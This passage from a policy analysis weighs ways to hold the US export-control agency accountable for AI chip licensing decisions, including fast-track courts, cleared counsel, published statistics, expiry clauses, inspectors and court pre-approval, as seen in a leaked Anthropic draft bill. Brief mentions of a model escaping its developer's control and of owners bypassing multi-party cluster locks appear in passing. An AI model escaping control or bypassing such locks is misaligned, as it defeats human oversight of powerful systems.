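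The closest precedent is the Arms Export Control Act, which governs weapons exports. Cordell pointed out that the Act has no exemption like the one for dual-use goods, although decisions under it are at least as sensitive. The Act does bar review of which items belong on the weapons list, much as the House bill would have done for dual-use goods.

Cordell conceded that the evidence of mistakes at Commerce was partly anecdotal. One example was the 1982 dispute over American controls on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Another concerned wire-bonders, machines that connect a chip to its package.

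The strongest objection to judicial review is still the risk of injunctions, which could let chips leave during a case. Congress could address this by allowing review without interim relief. Courts sometimes send a flawed decision back to an agency but leave it in force while the agency fixes it, and a statute could make that the only remedy for a chip restriction. The drawback is that an exporter with a good case would still have to wait. Commerce's other objection, that lawsuits would overwhelm it, is weaker because, as Cordell noted, challengers would still have to show standing, wait for a final decision and use the agency's own appeals first.

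In a 2025 comment, Moloney argues for reform without repeal. He would leave national security decisions to BIS's experts, and he says the committee that runs the Entity List should protect its authority by explaining its decisions better, hiring more staff and setting deadlines it can meet. The regulations call for a vote within 30 days after the chair circulates a removal proposal. Hefei Bitland, a Chinese computer maker, was on the list from July 2020 to October 2024, and three other companies waited about three years to be removed.

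Moloney's main argument to BIS is that careful reasons will persuade judges, who may give weight to an agency's thorough and consistent reasoning under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944). But as long as the exemption stands, judges will rarely consider those reasons. BIS would have more reason to adopt Moloney's reforms if Congress also adopted some of Cordell's.

### One court and a fixed timetable

Congress could keep review but make it fast. It could follow the 2024 law that gave ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, 270 days to sell the app's US business or see it banned. That law makes it illegal to provide services that distribute or update a covered app (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

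The TikTok law sent every challenge to the D.C. Circuit, skipping the district courts, according to Mondaq's *Congress takes aim at TikTok and other foreign adversary controlled applications*. BillSponsor's *Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* gives a 90-day deadline for challenging decisions under the law.

The case moved quickly:

- May 7, 2024: TikTok files its *Petition for Review of Constitutionality* (2024).
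- September 16: The judges hear argument.
- December 6: The D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024) upholds the law, 213 days after the petition.
- January 17, 2025: The Supreme Court affirms, a week after hearing argument and two days before the ban begins.

The judges ruled in time, though the law gave them no deadline, because the ban had a start date and both sides had asked for a decision by December 6. A statute for chips would need to set its own deadlines. It could give a refused exporter 30 days to file, BIS two weeks to produce its record and the court 120 days after filing to rule. Nvidia would then have an answer about the Shenzhen order within five months of the refusal, compared with the two years Changji Esquel waited before losing its appeal.

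TikTok's case raised one constitutional question about one statute, while BIS decides tens of thousands of license applications a year. Congress could keep the number of cases small by limiting the procedure to refused licenses above a set amount of computing power. An appeals court takes no testimony, so it depends on the agency's file, but a file is often enough for a judge to catch a factual error, as the WuXi AppTec ruling showed.

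A more serious problem is that the fast procedure, which tested whether the government could impose the TikTok ban, offered no practical way to test whether the President could set it aside. On his first day back in office, President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the ban, and he extended that instruction several times while negotiating a sale.

### Lawyers who can see the secret evidence

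A judge can review evidence privately to protect secrets, but then nobody argues about what the evidence means. In *Al Haramain* the judges suggested using an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance review the evidence. Lawyers with clearances have represented detainees at Guantánamo Bay for about two decades. They read classified files at a secure site and may not discuss them with their clients without permission.

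If the government refused Nvidia a license to export chips, the company's security-cleared lawyer might learn that officials suspect the Shenzhen buyer because of an intercepted message. The lawyer could point out that the message names a different company with a similar name, without telling Nvidia that the message exists.

The main weakness of relying on lawyers with security clearances is that the executive decides who gets one. In early 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend clearances held by lawyers at several firms that had represented his opponents or employed people who investigated him. Judges struck down a number of these orders, but the orders could still make companies wary of hiring such firms to challenge the government. Clearances can also take months, and officials may fear leaks to a foreign buyer.

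A standing pool of lawyers whom the court chooses and the government clears in advance would reduce all three problems. The secret court that approves intelligence surveillance already has one. Since 2015, its judges have been able to appoint cleared outsiders to argue cases that raise new legal questions, because otherwise only the government would appear.

That precedent suits license approvals especially well, because both parties to an approval also want the same result. Congress could have an appointed lawyer read the file on a very large sale and argue against the sale. This would work only if some body held hearings on approvals, and none now does.

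Secrecy may matter less often than the government suggests. The Supreme Court decided the TikTok case on the public record, without relying on the classified evidence the government had filed, and Justice Gorsuch approved that choice in a separate opinion.

### Written reasons and published statistics

ECRA already contains questions that Commerce could answer in written reasons. When Commerce controls "emerging and foundational" technologies, it must consider how far other countries have developed them, how the control would affect American research, and whether it would slow the technologies' spread. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) applies these questions to AI hardware and concludes that chip controls bring marginal short-term benefits and may be counterproductive overall.

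A supporter of chip controls can reject that conclusion and still want BIS to answer the questions. If BIS answered them for every major refusal, approval or policy change on compute, Congress could see whether the agency judged similar buyers by the same standard.

Officials can meet a duty to give reasons with boilerplate, as BIS did when it told Judge Bates that releasing its Entity List file would gravely damage security. The remedy is to require factual claims that could be proved wrong, such as "The buyer supplied servers to a military university in 2024" rather than "The buyer threatens national security."

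Published statistics would matter more for approvals, which generate few complaints. Congress has set two precedents. In 2021 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released figures showing that over about six months Commerce had approved licenses worth some $61 billion for suppliers of Huawei and nearly $42 billion for suppliers of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. A law enacted in August 2025 requires Commerce to report to Congress every year on license applications for listed parties in arms-embargoed countries. It covers only companies on BIS's own lists, so it omits those that only the Pentagon has listed, apparently including Tencent and Alibaba.

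Total computing power would be a more useful figure than the number of chips, because chips differ in strength. AMD's MI325X, for example, has about a third more processing performance than the H200. By a rough calculation, the 879,868 chips that BIS approved for Chinese companies by May 2026 add up to about 15 billion TPP, nearly 1,300 times the size at which a data center serving Chinese customers triggers the remote-access rule.

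Sellers would object that even totals reveal trade secrets, which is a reasonable concern with only two American suppliers. If BIS published the number of chips approved for China last month, Nvidia could subtract its own and learn AMD's. Delaying publication by a quarter or two would remove most of the information's commercial value. Listed companies already tell investors about large sales, and Mast's release has since disclosed the approvals in more detail than a quarterly table would.

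### Expiry unless Congress approves

Several members of Congress want emergency powers to lapse unless Congress votes to keep them. Senator Mike Lee's 2019 ARTICLE ONE Act would end a national emergency after 30 days without such a vote. In April 2025 Senators Maria Cantwell and Chuck Grassley proposed a similar rule for tariffs. Their Trade Review Act would require the President to notify Congress of a new tariff within 48 hours, and the tariff would end after 60 days unless Congress approved it.

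Present law is weak because Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to stop a determined President. An expiry rule would reverse this burden by requiring the President to win a majority of both chambers to continue a measure. The Supreme Court's ruling against legislative vetoes is no obstacle, because an approval would be an ordinary law that the President signs.

Expiry would work badly for a restriction on chips. A Chinese buyer facing a 60-day ban would schedule its order for day 61 and hope that Congress did not extend the ban. Opponents of the control could end it without winning a vote, by delaying an extension in either chamber. A longer period, such as two years, would reduce the problem. Keeping the control in force until Congress voted on it would remove the problem, but the rule would then no longer be an expiry clause.

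For export approvals, the clause has to take effect before shipment, because a license that expires after delivery no longer prevents the export. The Atomic Energy Act, which covers exports of nuclear technology, is a closer precedent than the emergency bills. Most nuclear cooperation agreements take effect unless Congress objects, but Congress must pass a law to approve an agreement that departs from the Act's safeguards. India's 2008 agreement needed such a law because India did not accept international inspection of all its reactors. The House passed it 298 to 117 and the Senate 86 to 13.

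Congress could treat chip licenses the same way. Ordinary sales would go through the 30-day window in AI OVERWATCH, and sales above a very high threshold would need a vote of approval. Opponents would say that Congress rarely finds time to vote on anything, so requiring approval amounts to a ban. Congress's approval of the nuclear agreement with India partly answers that objection, but President Bush had made the agreement a priority and a large bipartisan majority supported it. Most chip buyers could not count on either.

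### An inspector or an independent board

A board with access to every file could compare a refused company with a favored one, which no single lawsuit can do. Its staff could also learn the technology, so that BIS and its overseers depended less on what sellers told them. Nuclear regulators place resident inspectors at power plants for similar reasons. A resident inspector at BIS would have permanent access to the licensing system and would see applications while officials were still deciding them, instead of years later in an audit.

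Sastry and colleagues discuss a more ambitious form of shared control for chips. Hardware or software could require several parties to consent before anyone used a very large cluster for a risky training run. No official or company could then unlock the cluster alone, although engineers have not shown that such a system would stop a determined owner from bypassing it.

Any board's independence depends on who can dismiss its members. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programs, has five seats. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving it without a quorum. That May, the Supreme Court let him keep members of two other boards out of office while their lawsuits continued.

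Congress could instead place the inspector in the legislative branch. The President cannot remove the head of GAO, who serves a 15-year term. But the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an officer whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. GAO staff could therefore read a license file and warn the committees, but could not veto the license.

Congress has to choose between an inspector who can stop a sale but whom the President may be able to fire, and one who can only report but whom the President cannot fire. The second looks better for approvals. A prompt and credible warning could lead Congress to contest a sale during the 30-day period that AI OVERWATCH envisages, whereas the President would target a board with a veto first.

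### Asking a court first

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill concerns AI models, not chips, but it contains the strongest prior judicial control recently proposed for AI.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a bill under which the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

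The process would have several steps:

1. An independent evaluator, registered with Commerce, tests the developer and its models. The developer may pay for this if the fee does not depend on the result.
2. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk of a listed kind reports it to Commerce within 72 hours.
3. Commerce petitions a federal judge in Washington and makes its own detailed case.
4. The judge decides every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, and must weigh the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

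No other federal agency or officer could suspend a model, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

Anthropic had recently experienced the alternative. In mid-June 2026 it took its two newest models offline because the administration had ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using them (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). Bot Mutiny, citing Politico, reported that officials and executives settled the matter in a rush of phone calls. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after reviewing its security concerns (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). It never explained those concerns, according to Zafar (*Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, 2026).

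The episode lasted under three weeks, much less time than any of the court timetables above. Negotiation was faster for Anthropic than a lawsuit would have been, but it produced no reasons, no public record and no rule that another company could rely on.

Critics said the draft would make it too hard to stop a dangerous model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the judge would have to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, noted that evaluators would need no license and predicted that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit.

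The most basic criticism comes from Mowshowitz (2026), who argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that frontier AI may cause irreversible harm, so the government should block first and defend itself in court quickly afterwards. Mowshowitz agrees that the June order was a terrible way to do this, and wants a formal procedure to replace it.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that a court could act quickly in an emergency, as courts do over urgent workplace and chemical dangers, and that the power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse. But Mowshowitz points out that the workplace safety law lets a judge halt a dangerous condition without first notifying the employer. That precedent therefore supports a faster and easier way to block a model than critics find in the draft.

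Cimino also said that the proposal would not replace export controls, and the June order was one. If officials could still use an export control to take a model offline, they could bypass the court requirement and the protection it gives developers.

The draft's test would be unworkable for chips. To refuse the Shenzhen order, BIS would have to show that 10,000 H200s posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The danger from chips builds over years, through models the buyer has not yet trained, so BIS would lose almost every case. A lower standard of proof would help BIS, but if it had to go to court first, the chips could leave in the meantime unless the law blocked their export until the court ruled.

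The government would have to ask a judge for permission to license a sale. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is the nearest model, and its record is discouraging because it rejected about a dozen of more than 33,000 applications from 1979 to 2012. Its defenders say that officials withdrew or narrowed other applications after judges raised questions.

Asking federal judges to decide whether a sale is wise also raises a constitutional doubt, because they decide legal disputes and do not run licensing programs. In 1930 the Supreme Court refused to hear a radio-license case because it concluded that Congress had made the lower court act as an administrative body. A judge could more safely check whether BIS had made the findings that the law requires.

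### The designs against the four tests

The ratings below assume Congress has written each design as well as it reasonably could. They measure only accountability, and the last column gives each design's main drawback. A dash means the design does not address that test.

| Design | Decision | Reasons | Record | Reversal | Speed | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower exemption | Restrictive | Good | Good | Fair | Poor | BIS can refuse again after losing |
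| | Permissive | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Few people have standing to sue |
| One appeals court, fixed dates | Restrictive | Good | Good | Fair | Good | The judges depend on BIS's file |
| | Permissive | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Few people have standing to sue |
| Cleared counsel and summaries | Restrictive | Fair | Good | – | Fair | The executive controls clearances |
| | Permissive | Fair | Good | – | Fair | Somebody must first create a hearing |
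| Written reasons and statistics | Restrictive | Good | Fair | – | Fair | An explanation does not reopen a sale |
| | Permissive | Good | Good | – | Poor | Figures may appear after the chips ship |
| Expiry unless Congress approves | Restrictive | Good | Fair | Good | Good | Controls lapse if Congress does nothing |
| | Permissive | Good | Good | Good | Good | Sound sales fail if Congress does nothing |
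| Inspector with live access | Restrictive | Fair | Good | – | Fair | The inspector cannot order a license |
| | Permissive | Fair | Good | – | Good | The inspector can warn but not stop a sale |
| Court approval first | Restrictive | Good | Good | Good | Good | Chips may leave before the judge rules |
| | Permissive | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good | The judge hears only one side |

The two court reforms differ most between the rows. An exporter whose license BIS refuses will use any route to court that Congress opens, but a statute cannot create the injury needed to sue for people who merely fear the consequences of a sale. Congress could help slightly by giving American buyers a right to their place in the queue for chips, since a buyer who lost that place would have a concrete injury. The judge would still be considering the delayed order, and the risk from China only incidentally.

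Expiry and prior court approval, by contrast, make the government's action depend on another body's agreement. This protects the public when the action is a shipment but exposes it when the action is a ban. If Congress did nothing for 60 days, 50,000 chips would stay in the United States under a clause requiring its approval for the shipment, but would be released under a clause requiring its approval for the ban.

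A law that treats relaxations and restrictions differently also needs a way to tell them apart, since officials would have a reason to choose the more convenient label. The January 2026 rule loosened the review of H200 sales but added certifications and laboratory tests, so BIS could have called it either one. A workable test, whatever the label, would be whether the decision lets any buyer receive chips that it probably could not have received under the previous rules. Both the January rule and BIS's announcement that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule meet that test.
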